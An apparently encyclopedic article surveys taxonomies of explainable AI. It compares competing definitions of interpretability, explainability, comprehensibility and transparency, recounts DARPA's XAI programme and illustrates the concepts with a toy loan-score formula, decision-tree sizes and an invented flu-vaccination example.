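# Taxonomies of explainable AI: interpretability, transparency, justification and the classification of explanation methods

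## Opaque models and the demand for explanations

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them, or are affected by their output, such as loan applicants. Its main subject is machine learning, in which a computer derives a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. Many of these rules predict well, but people cannot understand them. Researchers have developed many techniques to address this problem and several competing ways to classify the techniques. The field's central terms (interpretability, explainability, transparency and justification) overlap and are often used interchangeably.

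### The parts of a model

A trained model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an output, such as a score or a category. The entries in the description are called features. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) lists the average age of an applicant's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments among the features in the credit models of the American company FICO. The model's parameters are numbers that determine how much each feature counts and how features combine. During training, an algorithm goes through past cases with known outcomes and adjusts the parameters to bring the model's outputs closer to those outcomes. The output for a given case is called a prediction, even when it isn't a forecast, as when a model labels a photograph "cat".

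Models differ enormously in size. FICO uses logistic regression, which attaches one weight to each feature, and gives interpretability as a reason. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic units. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a long survey of the field, describes such networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters. Large language models now have billions of parameters.

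### A loan score with four possible applicants

Consider a model small enough to write on one line. A bank scores applicants by

f = 2A + B + 2AB

where A = 1 means that the applicant has a steady income, B = 1 means that the applicant has missed no payments, and either is 0 otherwise. The features are A and B; the parameters are 2, 1 and 2. The last term, an interaction, adds two points only when both conditions hold. Only four kinds of applicant are possible.

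| Steady income (A) | No missed payments (B) | Score f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

An applicant with a steady income and a clean record scores 5 and wants to know why. One clerk could explain that she got 2 points for the income, 1 for the record and 2 for the interaction between them. Another might work out what she would have scored without each attribute. She would have scored 1 without the steady income and 2 without the clean record, so the income is worth 4 points and the record 3. Both statements are true, but they add up to 7 points instead of 5 because removing either attribute also removes the interaction term, so the second clerk counts it twice.

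For the contributions to add up to 5, the two shared points must be divided between income and the record. An even split gives income 3 points and the record 2. If we start from zero and add income first, income contributes 2 points and the record 3. If we add the record first, income contributes 4 and the record 1. The formula provides no reason to prefer any of these divisions. A loan officer might instead answer, without any arithmetic, that people with a steady income and a clean record usually repay.

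People who want an explanation may also be asking different questions. *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (2024) lists, among the things an explanation may address, why a model made one prediction instead of another and what would change the prediction. The answer to "Why 5 and not 2?" is the payment record, but the answer to "Why 5 and not 1?" is the income. The complete formula is visible here, so the ambiguity cannot come from difficulty in seeing how the model works.

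### Complexity and secrecy

A model is a black box to anyone who cannot follow how it gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because someone keeps it secret. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from machine learning algorithms and their scale. The last two are parts of the same problem, since whether a model is too complex depends on who is trying to follow it.

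Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. If the bank hides its formula, the loan score is a black box to the applicant but not to the bank's own analysts, and publishing the formula would solve the problem. Publishing every parameter of a deep network would explain very little. *Asking 'Why' in AI* (Preece, 2018) argues that a record of the rules applied by an older, rule-based system may or may not help a reader, whereas the weights of a multi-layer network are unlikely to inform anyone. The paper also recalls Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated the spread of flu from web searches. It matched official statistics extremely well for a time and then failed. Outsiders could not see how the algorithm worked or how sensitive it was to particular search terms, and Preece complains that they had no way even to ask the system.

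An outsider can sometimes experiment on a model by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Explanation methods that need only these are called model-agnostic, because they work on any model. Anyone who could submit four test applications to the bank would get back 0, 1, 2 and 5, and could reconstruct the formula exactly. With twenty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a million possible applicants, so the experimenter would have to test a sample and approximate the formula.

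### What one may want explained

The thing an explanation accounts for is called its explanandum. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) attributes much of the confusion in the field to explanations that don't make their explanandum clear. It points out an easily overlooked distinction between a model's prediction and the thing being predicted. An explanation of why the bank's formula gave the applicant a 5, for example, may be a poor explanation of why she does or doesn't repay.

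The most familiar kind of explanation is local, meaning that it explains a single prediction. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) denotes the local explanation by e(f(x)) and the global one by e(f), where f is the model, x an input and e the explanation method. The table of four applicants is a global explanation of the loan score, and 2 + 1 + 2 is a local one. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that explanations of single predictions may not hold for other cases. In the loan score, for example, a clean record is worth three points to an applicant with a steady income but only one to an applicant without.

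One can also ask why the parameters have the values they have, for example why a steady income adds two points rather than one and a half. To answer this, one has to look beyond the formula to the training procedure and the quantity it minimises. Lipton points out that this quantity is usually just prediction error, while the people who commission a model often want more. A hiring model, for example, should promote productivity and also meet ethical and legal requirements, which are hard to express as a number to optimise.

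The reason for a prediction may also lie in the data. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned lower risk to patients who also had asthma. An explanation that cited the asthma would have described the model correctly but omitted the reason for the pattern, which was that asthma patients in the records had received more aggressive treatment and therefore died less often. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) divides a system into data, features, model and data pipes (the code that carries the data between them) and observes that the explanation for a prediction may lie in any of the four. If a faulty import sets B to 0 for every applicant, our applicant scores 2, and no analysis of the formula will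 show why.

The last object of explanation is the decision to use the system at all. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021), which follows the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI, counts business models among the things to explain, alongside datasets and processes. Courts, for example, have used algorithms to predict whether a person will reoffend. Even a full account of how the algorithm arrived at a defendant's score would not answer the objection, which Lipton makes in a footnote, that punishing people according to predicted risk is wrong under most circumstances.

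### How the field formed

Researchers were already studying how computers could explain their reasoning in the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, before deep learning. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. A funding programme of DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, made the name popular. According to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), DARPA drew up the programme in 2015. Gunning presented it to prospective applicants in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and the work began in May 2017 and ran for four years.

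*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the programme's aims. DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to a human user, characterise their strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how they will behave in future. The first of these abilities concerns single outputs, and the other two concern the system as a whole. The definition does not cover the training data or the decision to deploy, and it uses the word "explain" without saying what would count as explaining. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable", "comprehensible" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because the programme drew on the psychology of explanation.

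It was meant for the end user, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation from a data system and must decide whether to pursue it. An engineer looking for a fault needs a different kind of explanation. Preece finds this difference already recognised in the earliest work on expert systems.

Eleven teams developed techniques, and another studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA grouped the techniques into three strategies. "Deep explanation" modified neural networks to learn features that were easier to understand, or to generate explanations along with their outputs. "Interpretable models" learned more structured or causal models from the start. "Model induction" treated any model as a black box and inferred an approximate, explainable model from experiments on it. A much-repeated graph accompanying the plan showed accuracy falling as explainability rises, with deep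 learning at one end and decision trees at the other. Gunning and Aha call the graph notional, so the trade-off it shows is assumed rather than measured.

Under the evaluation plan, users were to perform tasks with the system's explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with an ordinary system that gave none. The teams would measure users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust.

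Publications multiplied at about the same time. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who searched the Scopus database in December 2019, date the spread of interest through the research community to 2017. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) searched Web of Science for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 2 works from 2017, 22 from 2018, 934 from 2022 and 1,963 from 2024. The timing fits DARPA's programme, but Kowalska and Kwaśnicka link the rise to the arrival of transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Publication counts cannot separate the two influences. The counts also depend heavily on the search phrase, and part of the apparent growth is a change of label. "Interpretable machine learning" already had 4 works in 2014 and reached 960 in 2024, while "interpretable artificial intelligence" had only 64 that year.

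Surveys became major reference points in this literature. *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues, 2026) found that a survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues was the most cited work in a sample of 1,521 documents, with 8,402 citations. The sample is small for a field of this size, but the ranking is plausible because newcomers needed an overview.

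### The cost of loose words

Researchers needed a taxonomy partly because their terms had no consistent meaning. Lipton noticed in 2016 that papers repeatedly called models interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that no one had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims only looked scientific. His reading of the literature suggested that the term was ill-defined.

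Suppose one paper calls the loan score interpretable because anybody can work it out by hand, and another calls a network with a million parameters interpretable because a separate program lists, for each applicant, the three features that moved the score most. The network fails the first standard and the loan score has no advantage under the second, so the word "interpretable" wouldn't help a bank choose between them. Lipton found the same conflict in how researchers talk about people, who count as interpretable because they can give reasons for their decisions, and as black boxes because nobody can follow how their brains work.

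The confusion extends to the definitions. *XAI Handbook* (2021) compares definitions from different papers. One paper defines interpretation as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision. Another defines explanation in nearly the same words, with "reasons behind" in place of "cause of".

Ten years after Lipton's paper, researchers still often propose explanation methods without formally defining what the explanations should achieve. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% contained a formal definition of what the explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the researchers' 88% of the time in a check of only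 25 items, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for this to matter much.

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had worked with explanation methods, and about three quarters said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, which makes the reported benefit hard to interpret. Satisfied users may also have been more likely to reply. Deep learning advanced by trial and error, well ahead of its theory, and this could be used to defend the current state of explanation research. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue in reply that deep learning had shared benchmarks on which researchers could see predictive performance improve, and that research on explanation has no comparable measure of progress.

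## Interpretability and explainability

In ordinary English, to interpret something is to work out what it means, and to explain it is to make it clear to someone else. Machine learning researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" to name properties of models. Some use the terms interchangeably, and those who distinguish them disagree about which is the stricter requirement.

### The rival definitions

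In 2016, Lipton sorted the uses of "interpretability" he found under two questions, "how does the model work?" and "what else can the model tell me?", rather than offering a single definition. He called the answers transparency and post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is one produced after the model has been trained.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, started from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defined interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive, so their definition relies partly on a term they leave open. A system can do without interpretability if its errors do little harm or long use has shown that it works, as with machines that sort letters by postal code. People need interpretability when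 the formal statement of a problem leaves something out, as when a bank wants a fair loan model but cannot write down everything it means by "fair". Doshi-Velez and Kim call this incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which can be quantified, as when engineers calculate the likely error in an estimate of a missile's position. The gap in the bank's definition of fairness cannot be measured in this way.

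Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, equates interpretability with explainability. He takes his definition of interpretability from Biran and Cotton: "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This is one of the definitions that *XAI Handbook* compares. For Miller, explanation is one way for the observer to reach that understanding, but the observer may also reach it without an explanation if the decision is easy to follow. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* quotes the same words from Biran and Cotton as a definition of explainability.

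Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) distinguish interpretability from explainability in *Explaining Explanations*. An interpretable description of a system is simple enough for its user to understand and uses vocabulary that is meaningful to that user. A complete description is accurate, and it becomes more complete as it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Explainability requires both interpretability and completeness, so every explainable model is interpretable, but the reverse is not always true.

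The bank's loan score from the previous section, f = 2A + B + 2AB, shows what completeness adds. Suppose a clerk tells the applicant who scored 5 that her steady income earned three points and her clean record two. This explanation is simple and adds up to her score. If she applied it to everyone, she would expect the four kinds of applicant to score 0, 2, 3 and 5, but they score 0, 1, 2 and 5. The formula is complete, and it is also interpretable to anyone who can read it. A complete description of a deep network would list all its operations and parameters, and no one could use it. Gilpin and colleagues therefore want explanation methods to offer descriptions ranging from the simplest to the most complete, and researchers to judge a method over that whole range.

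The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues instead defines interpretability as a passive characteristic of a model, the level at which it makes sense to a human observer. It defines explainability as an active characteristic that covers any action or procedure by which the model clarifies or details its internal functions.

Other authors, of whom the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best known, reserve "interpretable" for models that people can understand without help. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* reports her view that an interpretable model obeys constraints from knowledge of its domain, such as monotonicity. The loan score is monotonic because acquiring a steady income or a clean record never lowers it. Rudin does not accept the word for approximations that imitate a black box from outside. According to *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz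 and colleagues, 2022), she thinks such explanations may be unreliable and misleading.

These definitions conflict when applied to the same system. The large network discussed earlier comes with a separate program that lists three influential features for each applicant. Doshi-Velez and Kim can call this system interpretable to some degree, since it presents something in understandable terms. Gilpin and colleagues would call it explainable only if the lists also helped people anticipate what the network does. Rudin would not call it interpretable at all. Calling a model "explainable but not interpretable" is a contradiction as Gilpin and colleagues use the terms, but it describes a common situation as Rudin uses them.

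### Understandability, intelligibility and comprehensibility

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat understandability and intelligibility as synonyms. A model is understandable if a person can grasp what it does and how it works without an explanation of its internal structure or how it processes data. A driver can understand a car in this sense without knowing how the pistons work. According to Graziani and colleagues, however, Adadi and Berrada distinguish "understandable" from "intelligible". Graziani and colleagues call a system intelligible if it is both understandable and inherently interpretable, and inherent interpretability depends on the system's internal structure.

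Comprehensibility is an older idea, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define as a learning algorithm's ability to represent what it has learned in a form that people understand. They trace it to a postulate by Ryszard Michalski, an early machine learning researcher. Michalski required a computer that learns from examples to produce symbolic descriptions similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert would give after observing the same things. Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that translates directly into natural language, and the description should combine quantities with qualitative concepts.

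The postulate is stricter than the other definitions. "Applicants with a steady income and no missed payments score highest" satisfies it because a loan officer could have written that sentence. A neural network trained to return the same four scores would not, although a user could learn in a minute what it does. The postulate also excludes a correct and compact formula that no expert would think of writing. It ties comprehensibility to existing human expertise, which suits a system that advises experts better than one meant to discover something new. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that comprehensibility is hard to quantify, so researchers normally measure the complexity of the model instead.

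### Does an explainable model have to act?

The contrast between passive and active properties leaves unclear who acts. The clerk explains the loan formula, which does nothing to explain itself. The program that lists three influential features is also separate from the network it describes, and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call methods of this kind "external XAI techniques". If the model has to take the action, as their definition literally requires, most of the explanation methods in their survey do not make a model explainable.

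Some networks do meet the literal requirement. Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that classify an image and then generate a sentence beginning with "because". Developers train the sentence generator on large collections of explanations written by people, and in one such system it produces its text after the network has reached its decision. The system actively produces an explanation, but the sentence may describe how people would justify the answer rather than how the network reached it. Action by the model is therefore neither necessary for an explanation nor enough to guarantee a good one.

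Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, summarise how Ciatto and colleagues distinguish interpretation from explanation. Interpreting an object means assigning it a subjective meaning, and an object is interpretable for someone who can do this with little effort. Explaining an object means producing a more interpretable object from it, for instance by extracting a decision tree from a neural network. The model itself, another program or a person can produce this object. Interpretability comes first in this scheme because one has to know what makes an object easier to interpret before one can tell whether an explanation has succeeded.

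The distinction between a state of understanding and the activity that produces it is useful, but researchers disagree about which to call interpretability and which to call explainability. Verhagen and colleagues point out that Rosenfeld and Richardson reverse the labels, so that explainability is the user's ability to understand an algorithm and interpretability concerns producing a representation of its logic.

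### Where the definitions become circular

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do not keep to their own distinction between interpretability and explainability. They introduce interpretability as passive, but their glossary defines it as the ability to explain or to provide meaning in terms a human can understand, which is nearly the wording of Doshi-Velez and Kim. Explaining is an activity, and they had just assigned it to explainability. They add that the passive feature is "also expressed as transparency", and define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself.

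Together, these statements equate the ability to explain with being understandable without explanation. A loan officer is a counterexample, since she can explain her decisions without being transparent. So is a printed loan formula, which is transparent but comes with no explanation.

The definitions also refer back to one another. Interpretability is an ability to explain; an explanation must be comprehensible; comprehensibility means representing knowledge in an understandable way; and understandability means making a human understand. None of these definitions specifies what understanding is or how to recognise it. Verhagen and colleagues criticise the double definition of interpretability and conclude that the survey fails to resolve the ambiguity it was meant to remove. In their own table of definitions from the literature, explainability, interpretability, transparency and understandability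 each have at least one definition that amounts to how understandable the system is to people.

Circular definitions are common in the field. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* lists several, including "something is explainable when we can interpret it". Such definitions can still be useful, but only if at least one of their terms connects with something people can observe. The paper uses "understanding" as that term and defines explainability as insights that lead to understanding. It describes the process as reasoning about transparent information using what the person already knows.

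### Explainable to whom

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues adapt their main definition from the Cambridge dictionary, which describes an explanation as the details or reasons that someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They replace "someone" with the model and note that the suitability and clarity of these details or reasons depend on the audience. Their final definition therefore calls an AI explainable to a given audience if it supplies details or reasons that make its working "clear or easy to understand".

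The same model can be explainable to one group and obscure to another. Logistic regression, the method behind FICO's credit scores, has every property that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require of a transparent model, but they accept that a lay audience may still need diagrams or other aids. Some of these aids can mislead people. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* cites a finding by Bell and colleagues that people without technical training who see a drawing of a decision tree tend to assume that the top question is the most important. This is a mistake, because the loan score can be drawn as a tree that starts with income or as one that starts with missed payments, and both trees give every applicant the same score.

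Audiences also want explanations for different purposes. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues collected nine goals from the papers they reviewed and assigned a main audience to each.

| Goal | What the explanation should help people do | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | Judge whether the model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
| Causality | Find possible causal relations to test | Domain experts, managers and board members, regulators |
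| Transferability | See the model's limits and reuse what it has learned | Domain experts, data scientists |
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to the decision they face | Everyone |
| Confidence | Judge how stable and reliable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators |
| Fairness | Detect bias and check the model against ethical standards | Users affected by decisions, regulators |
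| Accessibility | Take part in improving the model without technical training | Product owners, managers, users affected by decisions |
| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, users affected by decisions |
| Privacy awareness | Learn what private information the model has captured | Users affected by decisions, regulators |

Trust, causality, transferability, informativeness and fairness already appear in Lipton's paper. Of the nine goals, informativeness is the most common in the papers that Barredo Arrieta and colleagues reviewed, followed by transferability and accessibility. They cite only one paper for privacy awareness. Trust accounts for only a small share, although introductions to the field often put it first. These counts describe what researchers write about, and loan applicants or regulators might well rank the goals differently.

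Goals can also conflict. An explanation that reveals what a model has stored about people may help a regulator protect them, but it can also expose the data to someone who would misuse it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warn that a model may meet a goal, such as deserving trust or transferring well to new problems, without being explainable.

### Contrast and selection

Miller's review of more than 250 publications adds what psychologists and philosophers know about the person who receives an explanation. He complains that AI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good.

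His most influential finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they expected. Miller calls the actual event the fact and the expected one the foil, terms he takes from the philosopher Peter Lipton (not the Lipton who wrote the paper on interpretability). Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but useless if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that just as well.

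Explaining why something happened is easier when it is contrasted with a specific alternative. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of arthropods into spiders, beetles, bees and flies. To explain why the program called an animal a beetle instead of a spider, one need only mention the animal's six legs. A full explanation would also have to cover the eyes, wings and stinger.

Miller reports a classification by Van Bouwel and Weber in which the foil may also be another object or another time. Our applicant might ask why she scored 5 and not 2, why she scored 5 when her neighbour scored 2, or why she scores 5 now when she scored 2 last year. The formula answers the first question, but the others require facts about the neighbour's income and payments, or about her own circumstances a year ago. An explanation method that uses only the model and the present application cannot supply these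 facts.

Most authors in Miller's review hold that every why-question contrasts a fact with an alternative, called a foil, even if nobody states it. Van Bouwel and Weber think this is true of people who ask because something surprised them, but that people who ask out of curiosity may only want to know how the fact came about. If they are right, a contrastive explanation suits an applicant who expected a better score but may not satisfy a scientist who wants to know how the model works.

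People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a possibly infinite number, and cognitive biases influence the choice. Miller adds that statistical generalisations are unsatisfying explanations without a causal account, and that explaining is a social exchange that depends on what the explainer believes the listener already knows.

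All this evidence comes from people explaining things to other people. Miller assumes that it also applies to explanations from machines, citing de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them. This assumption is reasonable for a system that converses with its users, but less obviously so for an engineer's debugging tool.

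Selection also conflicts with the completeness that Gilpin and colleagues demand. Miller suggests that when an explanation is meant to win trust, persuading the listener could in some cases matter more than conveying the true cause. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations users cannot understand. Both positions generally allow short explanations, but they differ when a short explanation omits something that would change the listener's mind.

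### Measuring a property that depends on the audience

One objection to all audience-relative definitions is that they are hard to apply. If explainability depends on the audience, researchers cannot determine it by examining the model alone. They have to test people, and a result for nurses may not hold for surgeons. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues admit that it is difficult to measure objectively whether somebody has understood something. They suggest measuring how far a method simplifies the model, for example by counting the parameters it removes. This measure is objective, but it ignores the audience they added to the definition. A decision tree with three questions about features named x17, x40 and x52 is very small, but a loan applicant would learn nothing from it.

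*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* takes the better approach of testing understanding by asking questions, as schools do. The bank could show clerks an explanation of one score, then ask them to work out others. Clerks who had learned "three points for income, two for the record" would give the wrong score for two of the four kinds of applicant. The result depends on the clerks, but it is still objective, just as a pupil's exam result is. The test needs unfamiliar cases, because people can memorise answers without understanding them. With only four kinds of applicant, a clerk could memorise the whole table.

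Verhagen and colleagues turn the same idea into a plan for experiments. Designers control what a system discloses and clarifies, and researchers then measure what users know as a result. However, results from one audience are a poor guide to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim hope to generalise by finding what tasks have in common, such as how much time people have and how experienced they are. A doctor at a bedside and a moderator checking a social media post both have to judge a single case quickly, so they may need similar explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim offer this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

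### Whether interpretability is one thing

Lipton argues that "interpretability" covers several ideas, and starts from why people ask for it. The usual measures, which can be computed for any model, compare a model's predictions with known outcomes. People who ask for an interpretation as well must want something that these measures omit.

People want interpretability for different reasons. A scientist may be looking for causes and a regulator for discrimination. Even "trust" has several meanings in Lipton's analysis. If it means confidence that the model predicts well, a sufficiently accurate model deserves it and interpretability adds nothing. It can also mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control. When handing over control, it matters which errors the model makes as well as how many, because a person who would have avoided those errors has reason to keep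 supervising.

The proposed remedies vary too, and Lipton divides them into transparency and post-hoc explanation. A system can have one without the other. People, for example, offer post-hoc explanations without being transparent. Mathematicians understand well how a linear model is trained, but nobody can hold a whole model with thousands of features in mind. Lipton concludes that "interpretability" does not refer to a single property. The common claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks is true of the training procedure but may be false of the models' size or how meaningful their features are. Anyone who makes such a claim should say which meaning they intend, and anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show that it achieves it.

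One could accept every step of this argument and still reject its conclusion, because a general word can be useful even when its components vary independently, as doctors find with "health". Doshi-Velez and Kim in effect take this view. They keep one broad definition and propose to discover its components by experiment. Researchers would build a large table recording how well each explanation method helps people with each real task, then look for a small number of underlying factors that account for the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim acknowledge that the table would be expensive, since every entry requires a study in a real application. Without it, Lipton's advice to name the intended meaning is safer, whichever side is right about the concept.

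### Attempts at a common vocabulary

Verhagen and colleagues tried to clarify the terms by arranging them in a sequence. A system that discloses nothing is incomprehensible. Transparency, which they define as disclosing relevant elements such as goals and decisions, makes the system interpretable. Explainability, which they define as clarifying how those elements relate, makes it understandable. In their example, a rescue robot announces that it will search the kitchen, and its human partner can guess why. If the robot adds that its sensors show two people trapped there, the partner knows the reason.

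The scheme is consistent and suits robots that work in teams with people. It fits the loan formula less well, because disclosing the formula also discloses how its parts relate, which the scheme treats as a separate step. The scheme also departs from earlier usage. It treats transparency as an activity, whereas Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat it as passive, and it uses "interpretable" for a halfway stage, whereas Rudin uses it for the standard a model should meet.

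Graziani and colleagues ran a larger project, which grew out of an online meeting in April 2021 to which the organisers invited 18 experts. It covers eight fields, including law, sociology and healthcare research. Their review of earlier definitions lists six works that equate "interpretable" with "explainable" and eight that separate them. The list is not exhaustive, so it is stronger evidence that the field is divided than that a majority separates the terms. Lipton's position is apparently hard to classify, since Graziani and colleagues cite him in one place as using the words interchangeably and in another as distinguishing them.

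Graziani and colleagues took their own definition from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another so that every theorem remains valid. They propose that an AI system is interpretable if its working principles and outcomes can be translated into language that people understand "without affecting the validity of the system". The comparison with translation is useful because it requires explanations to be accurate as well as clear. However, a false explanation does not affect the validity of the system, so the definition has to concern the validity of the translation. Graziani and colleagues also allow approximations that preserve validity as far as possible, whereas in logic a translation that loses some theorems has failed. Their definition therefore does not exclude the approximate explanations that Rudin refuses to call interpretable.

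The experts' taxonomy includes a legal and a sociological definition alongside the general one. The legal definition is about supplying meaningful information on a system's logic and consequences, and the sociological one is about a relationship of trust between human and machine. Graziani and colleagues say they want to make people aware of the different meanings and do not wish to impose one taxonomy over another.

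Usage has not converged since. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 100 articles reporting user studies and identified five dimensions along which researchers conceive of explainability. They write that researchers still frequently use "interpretability", "understandability" and "transparency" as synonyms for "explainability", and that the field lacks a unified, operational definition. They base the claim about synonyms on earlier reviews, not on their own count, but one taxonomy they summarise does describe interpretability and explainability together, as a system's capability to produce understandable and meaningful outputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues (2026) similarly found that few papers formally define what an explanation should achieve.

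Definitions of interpretability and explainability vary in their wording, but nearly all of them, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's and those in Zhang and colleagues' review, refer to a human who understands something. They differ on what that person has to understand and how much help they can have. An author can settle both points by calling a model interpretable to the degree that a stated group can make sense of it, and explainable if the model, or a method applied to it, can give that group details or reasons that make its workings clear.

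## Transparency

"Transparency" can describe a model that is understandable by itself, or an organisation that discloses how it built and uses a system. These two properties are independent, since a company can be open about a model that nobody understands or keep a simple one secret.

Lipton distinguishes three levels of model transparency according to what a person understands. Simulatability means understanding the whole model, decomposability means understanding its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency means understanding the algorithm that trained it.

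### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation needed to produce the prediction in a reasonable time. The loan score f = 2A + B + 2AB easily meets this definition.

Decision trees show that this definition combines two requirements. Each decision node in a tree tests a yes-or-no condition, and the result determines the next node, until the path ends in a prediction. In a full tree, the number of decision nodes doubles at every level. A full tree of depth 4 has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 decision nodes, and one of depth 20 has 2²⁰ − 1.

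| | Depth 4 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision nodes in the tree | 15 | 1,048,575 |
| Tests per prediction | 4 | 20 |

The deeper tree is about 70,000 times as large, but a prediction takes only five times as many tests. At one second per test, a person could get a prediction in 20 seconds but would need twelve days without a break to read the whole tree. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore have two subtypes, one based on the model's size and one on the work needed for a prediction.

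If a decision tree uses 20 yes-or-no features and every path tests all of them, the tree amounts to a list of about a million decisions, one for each possible combination of answers. An applicant who wants to check her own result needs only the 20 questions on her path, but a regulator who suspects discrimination also needs to know what happens on the other paths.

Two models can also rank in opposite orders on the two subtypes. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many trees. An ensemble of 500 full trees of depth 4 has 7,500 nodes, far fewer than the single tree of depth 20, but each prediction takes 2,000 tests instead of 20.

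Lipton concedes that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. That still leaves plenty of room for dispute about models with a few hundred parameters. But the limit is enough to support his conclusion that no family of models is intrinsically interpretable, since a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues agree, classifying a single perceptron, the simplest neural network, as simulatable but excluding rule systems with too many rules.

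### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if a person can understand what each input, parameter and calculation means. A decision tree is decomposable if each node corresponds to a plain description, such as Lipton's "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

Consider a linear model of apartment prices, which researchers used in an experiment described below. It starts from a fixed amount and adds $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot:

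price = constant + 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet

A buyer can discuss these weights. She may object, for instance, that nobody would pay $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment. Now remove the names:

price = constant + 350,000 × x₁ + 1,000 × x₂

The prices and the arithmetic are the same, but the buyer can no longer tell whether 350,000 is too much. Heavily engineered features have a similar effect. If x₁ were a weighted mixture of forty measurements, its weight in the model would mean nothing to most people, even if the developer published the formula for the mixture.

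Meaningful feature names are necessary but can create false confidence. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features such as old age. Invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens.

| | Vaccinated people who caught flu | Unvaccinated people who caught flu |
|---|---|---|
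| Older people | 80 of 800 (10%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Younger people | 2 of 200 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Everyone | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) |

In both age groups, the vaccinated people caught flu half as often as the unvaccinated. But most of the vaccinated people were old, and old people caught flu more often. A linear model whose only feature is vaccination would give it a weight of +2.6 percentage points. If we add a feature for age, the weight on vaccination becomes −5.5 points, the average of the reductions in the two groups.

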